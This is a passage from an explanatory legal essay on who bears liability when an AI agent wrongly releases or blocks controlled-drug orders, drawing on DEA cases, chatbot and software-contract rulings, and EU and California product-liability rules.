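Fining distributors for every wrongful block would probably be a mistake, because it would again give them a reason to ship suspicious orders. A regulator could instead penalise a distributor for failing to review a block by a deadline. The distributor can meet that deadline whether it decides to ship the order or not, so the penalty doesn't favour either decision.

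### "The software approved it"

If an agent releases a bad order, its operator probably could not defend itself before the DEA by saying that it relied on the software. In Masters' case, the DEA found Tru-Valu's orders of November 2010 suspicious because of what Masters already knew about the pharmacy, even though the software apparently had not held them.

The result would probably be the same with an AI agent, for two reasons. The registrant keeps the duty to report even if it delegates the work. The regulation also requires the registrant to "design and operate" a system that finds suspicious orders, so a registrant that blames its software for missing obvious ones may be admitting that it breached this requirement too.

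The defence could work better in a criminal case. Prosecutors convicted Rochester's chief executive with the help of emails that showed what he knew. If an agent reads the files, assesses the red flags and releases the order, no employee may have known enough to be guilty of a crime. The company would still face civil penalties, but the threat of prison would be a much weaker deterrent. An operator's board can reduce this problem by requiring a named executive to regularly read and sign for a sample of the agent's decisions. An executive who avoids reading them could then be accused of deliberately staying ignorant.

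### Companies bound by their automated systems

Outside the drug trade, courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their systems do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$650. The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning would also fit a case in which an ordering agent wrongly promises a pharmacy a delivery.

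Contract law in the United States can also bind an operator to what its agent does. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If an agent replies "order accepted" to a request for 15,000 tablets, the operator may have a contract to supply them before it has checked whether the order is suspicious. Drug laws would still forbid an improper shipment, but the customer might claim a breach of contract. The simplest protection is a term, repeated in the agent's replies, that makes every acceptance conditional on a compliance check.

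*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) takes up the harder question of what a company knows when only its software was involved. Automated programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades as an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what their programmer knew when he wrote them.

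That approach works badly for a language model, because its developer can't predict its assessment of a given pharmacy. The DEA's rule in the Masters case is easier to apply, because it depends only on what information the company had, whether or not anyone read it.

### What the developer may have to answer for

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

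If a defect causes an agent in a European warehouse to wrongly cancel an order for an epilepsy drug, and a child has a serious seizure as a result, the child's family could bring a claim against the developer. The directive therefore gives some victims of false positives a legal claim that American patients mostly lack. It doesn't cover a pharmacy's lost profits. An operator that substantially modifies the agent can also become liable as its manufacturer, so a wholesaler should get legal advice before retraining a model on its own orders.

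The United States has no equivalent federal law, but since 1 January 2026 California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The distributors made those arguments in Huntington, so most of that case would be just as difficult under the new law.

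A developer may also be liable because of what its product does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could sue the maker of recruitment software as an agent of the employers that used it. The applicant alleged that the software took part in rejecting people. That was an early ruling under discrimination law, and applying it directly to drug orders would be a stretch. But it suggests that developers take on more legal risk when they sell a system to make decisions rather than to display information.

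### Dividing responsibility for one order

The following division seems fair for an agent that handles controlled drugs. It partly follows the law described above and partly goes beyond it.

| Party | Should answer for | Should not be able to say |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every order it ships, reports or blocks, and the limits, data and authority it gives the agent | "The software approved it" |
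| Developer | Defects, false claims about what the agent can do, and updates that weaken its checks | "The operator should have noticed", if the operator had no way to |
| Person who approves a release | Ignoring evidence they saw or had time to find | "The agent recommended it" |
| Customer | False statements and forged documents | "The agent should have caught me" |

The operator is responsible first because it chose the agent and is the only party the DEA can hold to the duty to flag suspicious orders. It can try to recover money from the developer, but the contract may limit how much. If the operator pays a $100,000 penalty and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $20,000, the operator bears at least $80,000. Such a cap also gives the developer less reason to look for rare failures, so the operator should ask for a higher liability cap for failures to flag than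 for ordinary faults.

A reviewer who approves a release should be answerable for it only if they had enough time, could see the relevant records and had the authority to refuse. When one of these is missing, the blame belongs to whoever designed the job, even though the reviewer is the easiest to blame because their name is on the record. It would be unfair, for example, to blame a reviewer for missing a forged report if the company allowed 45 seconds for each order. An operator that wrote these conditions into its policy would have a reason to check reviewers' workloads before an accident.

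A customer who lies is to blame for the lie, but that doesn't excuse an operator that failed to check. Masters' customers told it implausible stories for years, and it still lost its registration. The operator may be able to recover its losses from the customer, if the customer can pay.

To help work out who caused an AI agent's mistake, an operator can rerun the same agent on the same order, which isn't possible with a human reviewer. Suppose a developer's update stopped the agent from checking hospices' phone numbers against a public register, and the agent then released a diverted order. If the updated agent releases that order in 60 of 100 reruns and the earlier version releases it in 20 of 100, the update accounts for about (60 − 20) / 60, or two-thirds, of the updated agent's releases. This assumes that the update never prevented a release that the earlier version would have made.

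A court could use such a figure to decide whether the update probably caused the release, or to divide the cost between the developer and the operator. But the test can't show what the customer would have done after a refusal, and it works only if the operator has kept the order, the documents, the instructions and both versions of the model. Developers often retire old versions, so the contract should require the developer to preserve them for as long as anyone can bring a claim.
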